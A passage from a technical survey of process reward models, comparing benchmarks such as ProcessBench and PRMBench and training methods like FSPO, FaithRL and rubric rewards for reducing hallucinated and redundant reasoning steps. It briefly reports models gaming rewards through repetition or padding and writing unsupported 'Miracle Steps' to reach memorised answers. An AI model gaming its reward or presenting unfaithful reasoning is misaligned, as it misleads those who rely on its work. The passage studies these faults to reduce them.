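| Human ratings (Lightman and colleagues) | A person's reading, up to the first bad step | Negative | Neutral, then counted as positive in scoring | Gives no information about steps after the first error |
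| Rollouts, hard estimate (Wang and colleagues) | Whether any completion reaches the known answer | 1 (pass) | 1 (pass) | Passes errors that the completer can recover from, and fails true steps on hard questions |
| Rollouts, soft estimate (Wang and colleagues) | The share of completions that reach the known answer | 0.75 | 1.00 | Mixes up the quality of the step with the difficulty of the question |
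| Judge with 16 votes (Rahman and colleagues) | The majority verdict of one model | Incorrect, unless the judge keeps making the same mistake | Correct | Repeats the judge's consistent errors |
| Planted errors (Li and colleagues) | Where the developer put the error | Fabrication | No error | May not resemble the errors that models make naturally |
| Entailment (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*) | Support in the source text | −1 | +1 if the model can follow the division, and certainly for a copy of the question | Can reject correct calculations that the text doesn't state |
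| Code execution (*SCI-PRM*) | Whether the code runs, then rollouts and a judge | Passes execution, so the second stage has to catch it | Passes, or has nothing to run | Passes working code that answers the wrong question if the second stage misses it |

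## How well do reward models recognise hallucinated and unnecessary steps?

Two public tests measure how well PRMs spot bad steps. ProcessBench (2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench (2025) tests for different kinds of fault separately, including redundancy. On these tests, the better PRMs detect roughly 40% to 75% of false steps, but several of them accept about 95% of redundant ones.

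### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Steps after the first error don't count, because a step can follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it debatable whether the step itself is wrong.

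Experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled the solutions, and three out of at most five had to agree on each one. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the test probably leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge.

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. On OlympiadBench it found the right step in 35.7% of flawed solutions ($a_f$) and accepted 87.3% of sound ones ($a_s$), which gives this F1 score:

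$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s} = \frac{2 \times 35.7 \times 87.3}{35.7 + 87.3} \approx 50.7$$

An ordinary average would give 61.5. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two figures, which for most PRMs is error detection. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that finding errors on ProcessBench is generally harder than recognising correct solutions. There are exceptions that the F1 score alone doesn't reveal. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, had an F1 score of 57.8 on the same problems. It found 61.4% of the errors but accepted only 54.6% of the correct solutions.

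A high ProcessBench score doesn't show that a PRM can recognise redundant steps. The labelling guide lists mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, as well as missing conditions or justifications, but not steps that add nothing. In the pen chain, the correct answer is step 3, because the surcharge is an unwarranted assumption. A PRM that stopped at step 2 because it repeats step 1 would be marked wrong. It would also be marked wrong if the surcharge were absent, because the whole chain would then count as sound. ProcessBench therefore slightly favours PRMs that ignore redundancy.

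### Testing each fault separately

To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o add a particular kind of fault to each one. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the results and judged over 92% of the changes correct. The test has 6,216 items, which average 13.4 steps each, about two of them faulty. One category has no faults and checks whether a PRM accepts several correct solutions to the same problem.

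The PRMBench score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising good steps and one for recognising faulty ones. Here F1 combines precision and recall, so the scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench scores. The first four columns of scores in the table come from Song and colleagues (2025). The last column gives the scores that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* for the larger of their own two PRMs.

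| What the planted steps do | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | ReasonEval-7B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add something the solution doesn't need (redundancy) | 80.2 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Loop back to an earlier step (circular logic) | 81.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
| Contradict an established fact | 84.8 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Contradict another step | 85.0 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 76.1 |
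| Apply a rule that fails in this setting | 81.3 | 66.3 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 75.4 |
| State a falsehood with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.5 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Leave out a necessary condition | 81.6 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Subtly alter a true statement | 82.1 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 65.7 | 75.2 |
| Nothing wrong (another correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 65.5 | 60.1 | 68.8 | 74.6 |

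Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's released PRM, scores 49.0 for redundancy. About 13% of the steps in those items are redundant, so a PRM that approved every step would score about 46. The Qwen PRM comes close to doing this, detecting only 3.5% of redundant steps, compared with 43.3% of steps that contradict an established fact. The 72-billion-parameter version detects 5.4% and 50.6%, so a tenfold increase in size hardly helps with redundancy. The smaller version still scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, so a PRM can do well there while approving almost every redundant step.

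The volunteers scored only 4.6 points lower on redundancy than on contradicted facts, while the Qwen PRM scored 22.8 points lower. The human scores are rough, since one volunteer judged 50 items in each category, and redundancy that GPT-4o inserted on request may be easier to spot than redundancy that occurs naturally. Still, the gap suggests that the PRM's difficulty comes more from its training than from the task. The Qwen team's labels recorded only whether a step was correct, so they didn't train the PRM to reject a true restatement.

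ReasonEval supports this explanation. It scores redundancy separately from validity, and its 7-billion-parameter version had the best redundancy score of any PRM that Song and colleagues tested in 2025. On their version of the test built from physics, chemistry and biology problems, it scored between 69.4 and 74.5 on redundancy, while the Qwen PRM scored between 42.9 and 43.7. But the smaller version still missed three-quarters of the redundant steps in the mathematics items, where the 34-billion-parameter version scored only 54.8. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer of PRM800K's neutral steps, which are often redundant and which developers usually count as correct, but they leave this to future work.

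PRMs also have trouble with false steps near the start of a chain. Math-Shepherd's PRM and ReasonEval-7B detected later errors better than early ones, whereas commercial language models did about equally well at every position. Missing early errors matters because many errors in ProcessBench occur within the first few steps, and later steps may build on them.

Best-of-N accuracy would not have revealed these weaknesses. When Song and colleagues used the PRMs to choose among eight answers to competition problems, Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a correct one 74.3% of the time and the Qwen PRM 73.4%, although their PRMBench scores were 47.0 and 65.5. Song and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.05 between best-of-N accuracy and PRMBench score across seven PRMs and two sets of questions. In their fuller results, with thirteen PRMs and four sets, the correlation is 0.28, so the two measures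 are only weakly related.

### Does reasoning before judging help?

A generative PRM writes its judgement as text, and most analyse the step in words first. This analysis may help. In 2024 o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted as a judge, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that prompted models can do better than PRMs because they can think before deciding.

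In 2025, Rahman and colleagues' purpose-built PRMs scored lower on ProcessBench when they explained each verdict before giving it. Of two PRMs with the same base model and voted labels, the one that wrote only verdicts scored 67.5 and the one that explained first scored 65.7. With labels from single checks, explaining first lowered the score from 63.9 to 59.8.

The next table includes two other generative PRMs from 2025, R-PRM and GenPRM, with scores from the comparisons in *GPRM*. "False steps" is the average over PRMBench's four soundness categories: contradicted facts, contradicted steps, misapplied rules and confident falsehoods.

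| Judge | Reasons first? | ProcessBench | PRMBench, false steps | PRMBench, redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | No | 73.5 | 71.0 | 49.0 |
| R-PRM-7B (2025) | Yes | 70.4 | 71.2 | 52.2 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | Yes | 74.3 | 71.8 | 53.0 |
| GPRM-4B (2026) | Yes, with later steps in view | 74.3 | 76.2 | 68.2 |
| o1-mini (ProcessBench 2024, PRMBench 2025) | Yes | 87.9 | 72.1 | 65.6 |

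R-PRM and GenPRM score about the same as the Qwen PRM on false steps, and only three or four points higher on redundancy. GPRM-4B is smaller than all three but scores 15 points more than GenPRM on redundancy. It reads the rest of the solution before judging a step, along with its own verdicts on the earlier steps. It then considers whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it serves the original question, and whether it is correct in itself. Asking about later use and the original question comes close to asking whether the step is necessary, which may explain the improvement. But GPRM also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. (The o1-mini scores on PRMBench come from a sample of 394 items covering all nine categories, so its redundancy score rests on few cases.)

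GPRM-14B has the highest 2026 scores among the PRMs in these comparisons, with 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report leads of 5.4 and 7.8 points over strong baselines, measured against R-PRM. Against GenPRM, which is stronger, GPRM-14B leads by only 1.5 points on ProcessBench and by 7.2 on PRMBench. The lead may be larger on PRMBench because GPRM first trained on solutions with planted errors, which make up most of PRMBench, whereas the errors in ProcessBench arose naturally.

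Training and test data may also overlap. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every PRM trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison, because PRMBench is built from that dataset. GPRM's second training stage used hard examples from PRM800K. However, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 on PRMBench before that stage and 73.9 after it, so overlap from that stage can explain little of its advantage.

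On ProcessBench, o1-mini's 2024 result is still about 12 points above GPRM-14B's. The general-purpose models in both of GPRM's main comparisons date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

### When a judge flags a good step

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls rejecting a correct step an over-critical mistake and accepting a flawed solution an under-critical one. Judges that catch many redundant steps tend to be over-critical. GPT-4o caught 70.4% of the redundant steps in PRMBench in 2025, about twenty times the Qwen PRM's rate, but it accepted only 66.5% of the good steps. The average redundancy item has 15.3 steps, two of them redundant. At these rates, GPT-4o would flag about 1.4 of the redundant steps and 4.5 of the others, so roughly three-quarters of the steps it flagged would be good.

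Some of those objections may be fair, because the original PRM800K solutions can contain padding of their own, which PRMBench treats as correct. In an example from another category, Song and colleagues label a step as correct even though it only repeats the expression from the question.

A medical PRM in *MedPRMBench* is even stricter. In the 2026 results for redundancy, it caught 80.7% of faulty steps but accepted only 40.7% of good ones. Its figures for circular logic were almost identical (80.5% and 40.5%), which suggests that it tends to reject steps in general and has not learned to recognise either fault.

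A developer can make a judge stricter by changing the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this on omissions, where a chain leaves out something it needs. With a generic prompt, the judge detected 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed the types of error, it detected 79% and wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains. When the prompt told the judge to look for omissions, detection rose to 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Changing the prompt barely affected how well the judge detected contradictions and hallucinations.

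A PRM that reads a solution only up to the current step can also mistake a useful detour for an error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that without the later steps, their judge put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases. With those steps, the figure fell to 15.7%, largely because the judge stopped penalising such detours. Reading ahead takes no extra work when the solution is already complete. But in a search that chooses one step at a time, the model has to finish a solution from every candidate step before the PRM can score that step.

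Even rare false alarms accumulate over a long chain. Under the strict grading in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on very hard mathematics, a solution counts as correct only if every step does. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, which is close to the Qwen PRM's 5.2% on the PRMBench items with contradicted facts. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a fully correct 40-step chain passes is:

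$$(1 - 0.05)^{40} \approx 0.129$$

The PRM would therefore raise an average of two false alarms per correct 40-step chain and reject about 87% of these chains. It would reject only 34% of correct eight-step chains. To accept 90% of correct 40-step chains, it would have to flag no more than about 0.26% of correct steps.

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, so this effect barely shows up in the test. The sound OlympiadBench solutions average 8.7 steps. The table uses each judge's acceptance rate on them to estimate its false-alarm rate per step, then applies that rate to 40 steps, again assuming independence.

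| Judge | Sound OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Implied false alarms per step | Correct 40-step chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | 95.6% | 0.5% | 81% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (2024) | 87.3% | 1.5% | 54% |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 77.4% | 2.9% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | 54.6% | 6.7% | 6% |

These are extrapolations, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a judge flags every step of an unfamiliar method, its false alarms will fall in fewer chains, and more of the other chains will pass. But long chains from reasoning models contain more checks and changes of direction, which could raise the rate of false alarms per step.

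The effect also depends on how a developer combines the step scores. If one flagged step is enough to reject a chain, the PRM in effect penalises length, because longer chains are more likely to contain a false alarm even when every step is necessary. Averaging the scores avoids this, since two false alarms in 40 steps lower the average by only 5%. But a single invented surcharge in a 40-step chain would lower the average by only 2.5%.

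## Does penalising hallucinated steps reduce them?

Models trained against hallucinated steps usually write fewer of them. However, most of the evidence comes from small models, and in most of the experiments another model counted the errors. In the most detailed experiment, the penalty seems to explain less of the improvement than a second technique used alongside it.

### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues had people check 200 correctly answered problems per model for trace errors, which are wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. The table shows seven of their models, all based on the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Each generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. The last column is the product of the two success rates, which estimates how often a model gives the right answer without a wrong step.

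| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Right answer, no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 83% |
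| Reinforcement learning with an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 84% |

With majority voting, training on final answers alone left far more trace errors than imitating human solutions. In one solution, the model trained on final answers wrote that a man who uses six face masks a day "goes out 6 face masks every day", yet its final answer of 12 masks in two days was correct.

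None of these methods penalises a step directly. In the PRM version, the model proposes 96 candidates for each step, keeps the one with the highest score, and then learns to imitate the resulting solutions. Steps with low scores drop out of the training data. This extra training had little effect on trace errors, which were 3.5% when the PRM only chose among finished solutions and 3.8% when the model had also trained with it. But for the reinforcement-learned models, raters checked only solutions that a reward model had picked, so the figures don't measure how many wrong steps those models write in a single attempt.

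Using human step labels also did little better than using a reward model trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

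The raters often disagreed. The 3.8% error rate would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 7.1% if one rater was enough. For final-answer training with majority voting, the corresponding range is 7.9% to 31.7%. The best models are therefore too close to rank, but the gap between them and the final-answer model is probably real.

### Reversing the advantage of a false sentence

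Developers who train with GRPO can penalise a sentence directly by changing its advantage. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) does this with factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO).

Li and Ng argue that outcome rewards make models hallucinate more, partly because the learning signal on hard questions is noisy. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of the training update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This shrinks towards zero as $p$ gets small, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high there. The variance relative to the square of the average update does grow. It is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 99 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Step scores could provide a steadier signal, but noisy training doesn't by itself explain why a model would invent facts.

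FSPO compares each sentence $z_j$ with a supplied text. The sentence scores 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 if the text does neither. The reward for a response $y$ with $N$ sentences adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

GRPO turns this into an advantage $A_i$ for the whole response. FSPO then reverses the sign for any sentence whose score disagrees with it:

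$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} -A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{fact}}(z_j) = -1 \\ -A_i & \text{if } A_i < 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{fact}}(z_j) = 1 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier GRPO example with four responses to the pen question, if the checker marks the surcharge as contradicted by the question, Response A gets 1 for its answer plus an average step score of 0.5. Its advantage is about +0.81, so the surcharge gets −0.81. In the step-level version of GRPO, the correct step after the surcharge cancelled the surcharge's penalty.

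However, the question doesn't mention surcharges, so a strict checker would call the sentence neutral. The sentence would then keep its response's positive advantage, which rises to about +0.91. Li and Ng meant the neutral score for phrases such as "Wait", but an invented detail can also receive it if nothing in the text contradicts the detail. The rule for failed responses has a similar gap, because it makes any supported sentence more likely, even one that merely copies the question.

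Li and Ng trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and on about 8,000 maths problems, which had only outcome rewards. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses the correct answer from two candidates, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Since guessing would score 50%, some of that gain may come from learning how to do the task at all. Doubling or quadrupling the number of Wikipedia questions gave worse results on HaluEval-QA.

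These tests score answers rather than steps, and the starting model had received none of the training. A better comparison is between FSPO and GRPO trained on the same data. FSPO did better on both HaluEval-QA and competition maths. Its sentences also had higher factuality scores, and its responses were about as long as GRPO's, so it didn't raise the average score just by writing more. But Li and Ng show the step scores only in a chart, without giving the numbers.

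### Cutting the chain at the first hallucinated sentence

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* measures ungrounded reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small (1.5-billion-parameter) model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers, most of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology and China Telecom, tested it on questions about news articles from the NewsQA dataset. Its answers were grounded in the article 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning chains had no hallucinated sentences.

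Some of those sentences had little to do with the answer, so the Harbin team traced the key path that led to it. They found the sentence whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, then the sentence that this one most depended on, and so on back to the article. Even counting only the sentences on this path, just 39.1% of chains were free of hallucinations.

Their training method, FaithRL, works as follows:

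1. The policy writes eight chains for a question.
2. The entailment model HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence against the supplied text.
3. If it finds an ungrounded sentence, the program cuts the chain there and the policy writes a new continuation from the grounded part. If the whole chain is grounded, the policy writes another one from scratch. Either way, there are 16 chains in total.
4. Each sentence receives a reward that depends on the final answer and on the entailment check.

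The resampling in the third step creates a step-level signal of its own. The old and new chains share an opening, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows the cut. If they earn $R$ and $R'$, the opening in effect receives their average, while the old and new endings receive $-(R'-R)/2$ and $+(R'-R)/2$ on top of it. But if both versions of the pen chain reach £8, their answer rewards are equal and cancel out. The surcharge then needs an explicit penalty, which the sentence rewards supply:

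| Final answer | Sentence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | −1 |
| Right | Ungrounded | −1 |
| Right | Grounded and new | 1 |
| Right | Grounded, but close in meaning to an earlier sentence | 1 − 0.2*k*, with a minimum of 0 |

Here *k* is the number of sentences so far that repeat the same earlier sentence. Two sentences count as a repeat if their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent meaning, are close enough. A separate penalty reduces the reward for chains that repeat too many word sequences.

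One training example shows why the team needed the penalty for close repeats. The model was asked which of two films had the older director. It repeatedly stated who directed each film and wrote more than a dozen times that one thing "aligns" with another. It gave both men's dates but never compared them. Such repetition is a form of reward hacking, and the penalty reduces the reward for each further repeat.

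The pen responses show that training can reinforce a repeated step despite that penalty. FaithRL calculates a sentence's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all the tokens in the group from the sentence's own reward. Suppose the sentences are equally long, the entailment model judges each one correctly, and the restatement counts as a repeat. The surcharge then has an advantage of about −0.98, so training makes it less likely. The restatement has a reward of 0.8, and the group average is close to zero because two of the four responses are wrong. Its advantage is about +0.82, so training makes it more likely. A first repeat gets a negative advantage only when the group average is above 0.8, which requires nearly all the responses to be correct and grounded. The penalty therefore has least effect early in training, when many answers are wrong.

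### What FaithRL changed

The next table averages results over five sets of questions with supplied texts. "Grounded" is the percentage of answers that another model, Qwen3-32B, judged to be supported by the text. "Accuracy" measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

| Training | R1-Distill-1.5B, grounded | R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B, grounded | Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, grounded | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy |
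|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20 | 44.87 | 81.32 | 60.21 | 90.12 | 69.25 |
| GRPO, final answers only | 77.29 | 38.71 | 80.00 | 63.73 | 81.80 | 69.90 |
| FSPO | 69.50 | 54.17 | 81.69 | 61.54 | 90.18 | 69.45 |
| FaithRL | 79.77 | 62.28 | 83.54 | 65.08 | 91.46 | 73.69 |

FaithRL scored highest on every average, but it improved groundedness less when the untrained model was already good. The gain was 13.6 points for R1-Distill and only 1.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO oddly lowered R1-Distill's accuracy even though it rewarded correct answers, which makes that result a rather weak baseline. FSPO barely changed the groundedness of the two Qwen3 models, a much weaker result than Li and Ng's own. However, the Harbin team was testing a competitor's method, on smaller models and with a modified prompt.

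On NewsQA questions that R1-Distill answered correctly, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 21.03% to 7.52% after FaithRL training. The share on the key path fell from 19.28% to 5.04%. Qwen3-1.7B started with fewer hallucinations and improved less, with its share across all sentences falling from 8.26% to 5.40%.

Qwen3-32B made these judgements too, while HHEM-2.1 supplied the training rewards. If HHEM-2.1 had done both, a policy could have scored well just by learning which errors it misses. HHEM-2.1 does miss some, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% against human labels on 200 responses. The team didn't check Qwen3-32B's sentence judgements against human labels in the same way, and they acknowledge that model judges can be biased or inconsistent.

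To find out which parts of FaithRL mattered, the team removed them one at a time from R1-Distill's training:

| Version | Grounded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithRL | 79.77 | 62.28 |
| Without the penalty for close repeats | 77.88 | 61.12 |
| Without the penalty for repeated word sequences | 74.09 | 54.65 |
| Without resampling | 67.19 | 54.31 |
| Untrained model | 66.20 | 44.87 |

Without resampling, the answers were hardly more grounded than the untrained model's, although every ungrounded sentence still received −1. Having a good alternative to copy seems to have helped more than the penalty alone. But the table doesn't include a version with resampling but no sentence penalty, so the penalty may still be needed alongside resampling. The scores cover only answers, so they don't show which part of the method removed the hallucinated sentences or whether the penalty for close repeats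 made the chains shorter.

### Fewer bad sentences, or more good ones?

The share of hallucinated sentences can fall without the model producing fewer of them. A 20-sentence chain with four false sentences is 20% hallucinated, but if the model adds 33 true sentences, the figure drops to about 7.5%. FaithRL's rewards provide some incentive for this kind of padding, so the lengths of the chains matter as much as the percentages.

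Padding alone could explain the fall from 21.03% to 7.52% only if R1-Distill's chains had become about 2.8 times as long, which is unlikely. During training, FaithRL generated an average of 337 tokens per sample for this model, compared with 1,027 for GRPO. Part of the saving comes from reusing the openings of cut chains, but even if the new continuations had contained no tokens, the eight original chains would have averaged at most about 675. The number of hallucinated sentences therefore probably fell as well, although this comparison is with GRPO's chains, not the untrained model's. A direct count before and after training would settle the question.

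Length also complicates the finding that GRPO makes reasoning worse. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* charts R1-Distill's progress on NewsQA, where GRPO's answers become more grounded while fewer of its chains are free of hallucinations. A single hallucinated sentence disqualifies a chain, so longer chains have more chances to fail. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, 46% of 15-sentence chains will be clean, but only 10% of 45-sentence chains. GRPO's long chains could therefore account for some of the decline, even if its individual sentences were no less reliable than before.

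### Do harmless hallucinations matter?

The Harbin team tested whether hallucinated steps matter when the final answer is correct. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the hallucinated steps in correctly answered problems. For example, if a chain had confused two people, a new question might depend on telling them apart. R1-Distill gave ungrounded answers to 59.48% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.75%.

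These rates exaggerate the danger because the team told GPT-5.2 to include distractors and make the wrong line of reasoning look simpler than the right one. GPT-5.2 wrote five candidate questions each time, and the team kept the one the tested model most often got wrong. They had no comparison set of equally tricky questions based on sound steps, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the original hallucination.

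The comparison between trained models is more useful. On the new questions, 65.54% of R1-Distill's answers were grounded after FaithRL training and 52.94% after GRPO. FaithRL's 12.6-point lead is about twice its lead on the original NewsQA questions. Removing hallucinated steps may therefore protect against mistakes that don't show up on those questions.

### Counting only the evidence that the answer needs

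A different method, also called *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter test by checking whether each step relies only on the facts required to answer the question. A true sentence from an irrelevant document fails, so the method also targets some unnecessary steps, though a restatement of a required fact still passes.

Their method changes the size of a step's advantage but not its sign. In a successful response, supported steps keep their full advantage and unsupported ones keep only a fraction, $\alpha$, which can be zero. In a failed response, unsupported steps take the full penalty and supported ones take only the fraction $\alpha$ of it. If response A has a positive advantage, its surcharge step receives a smaller reward than the other steps, or none, whereas FSPO could penalise it. This does less harm to true sentences that the checker wrongly rejects, but it also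 means that the surcharge step is penalised only when the whole response has a negative advantage.

Gui and colleagues also adjust the answer reward to the model's starting ability. If the model originally answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ incorrectly, the reward is $y_0$ for a right answer, $-x_0$ for a wrong one, and zero for wrongly declining to answer. For a model that starts with 60% right and 30% wrong, a guess has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds.

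On three sets of questions that require combining several documents, Gui and colleagues report 4.7 points fewer "hallucinations" and 1.6 points more correct answers than earlier reinforcement learning methods. By hallucinations they mean wrong answers here, not hallucinated steps. They also report that training increased the proportion of supported steps by 31.1% on tasks like those in training and by 6.5% on other tasks. The smaller gain on other tasks suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the training tasks. The method needs a list of the facts that each answer requires, which question-answering datasets often provide but ordinary users don't.

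### Right answers without a derivation

Competition maths has no source text to check against, so a hallucinated step there is often a conclusion that nothing earlier in the chain supports. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Miracle Steps" for sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and writes the correct value, *x* = 73, on the next line.

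Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often remembers the answer from its earlier training. To test this, they made a 4-billion-parameter model answer without writing any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had written Miracle Steps, and for 63% of those where it had made other kinds of error. They acknowledge that this fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, a penalty could also teach the model to write correct but unfaithful derivations for answers it already remembers.

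Their Rubric Reward Model penalises such jumps with a marking scheme for each problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the scheme, which awards up to 10 points for things like verifying a condition or linking one result to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to reproduce Gemini's marks. It gives one score to the whole solution, so it isn't a PRM, and a Miracle Step also lowers the reward for the sound steps around it.

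In tests on solutions with correct answers, the Rubric Reward Model detected flawed reasoning with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a published process reward model. But 17.6% of the solutions to which it gave full marks were flawed.

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems, one with outcome rewards and the other with rubric scores. Each copy then wrote 1,024 solutions to each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024. The outcome-trained model produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model for 62.6%. The models reached at least one correct answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, for 57.9% and 83.9% of the problems respectively. So the share of answered problems with no sound solution was about 54% for the outcome-trained model and 25% for the rubric-trained model.

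The kinds of error changed as well. The table shows the four types for which Mang and colleagues give before-and-after counts across four sets of maths problems. Gemini counted the errors, and every solution had the correct final answer.

| Error | Example | Outcome-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle Step | Jumps from *x* = −827 to the correct *x* = 73 | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected condition | Divides by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 232 | 113 |
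| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Gets −5 instead of 5 when only the size of the number matters | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71%, while harmless errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to the rubric-trained model's longer solutions, which offer more opportunities for small slips. In one geometry problem, the outcome-trained model misunderstood how to reverse a series of reflections and reached the right point by luck. The rubric-trained model solved the same problem properly, then made an arithmetic mistake in an added check. Both solutions count as flawed, although the second is much better.

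Longer solutions could also mean that the model had learned to increase its reward by writing more. Mang and colleagues reject this explanation because longer responses were less likely to be sound, with a correlation of −0.24. But harder problems usually need longer solutions and also produce more errors, which could create that correlation even if the reward favours length.

Another weakness of the 71% figure is that the counts leave out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct them. The rubric-trained model had learned to earn high marks, so this rule may well have hidden more of its errors than of the other model's. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training marks and judged the results.

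Human labels suggest a smaller overall improvement. To test Gemini as a judge, people checked 860 solutions with correct answers from the two models. Gemini rarely missed a flaw but wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound. By the human labels, 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 solutions (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%) were flawed. The sample wasn't designed to compare the models, and the rubric-trained one may have solved harder problems, where flaws are more likely. Still, the fall from 38% to 33% is much smaller than the drop in Miracle Steps. The training seems to have replaced many serious errors with milder ones, without making most of the flawed solutions sound.

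## Does penalising unnecessary steps shorten reasoning without losing accuracy?

Penalising unnecessary steps usually shortens reasoning without losing accuracy, at least for small models on maths problems. Four methods published in 2025 and 2026 shortened the same small model's reasoning by 41% to 64% without lowering its average accuracy, but ordinary penalties on total length achieved most of that saving. In three of the four comparisons, aiming the penalty at unnecessary steps saved a further 22% to 25% of tokens at about the same accuracy.

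### How much of a chain is redundant?

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* measures redundancy by cutting chains short. The researchers take a chain that reached the right answer, keep its first $k$ steps, and make the model answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens. The smallest $k$ that still gives the right answer is the critical point $k^*$. For a chain of $N$ steps, the redundancy is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

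If a model can already answer £8 after the first of the four pen steps, the chain is 75% redundant. The researchers ran this test on four models, with three chains for each of 60 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 problems. They then repeated it, giving the shortened chains to GPT-4o-mini instead of to the model that generated them.

| Model | Test | Average steps | Redundant for the model itself | Redundant for GPT-4o-mini |
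|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
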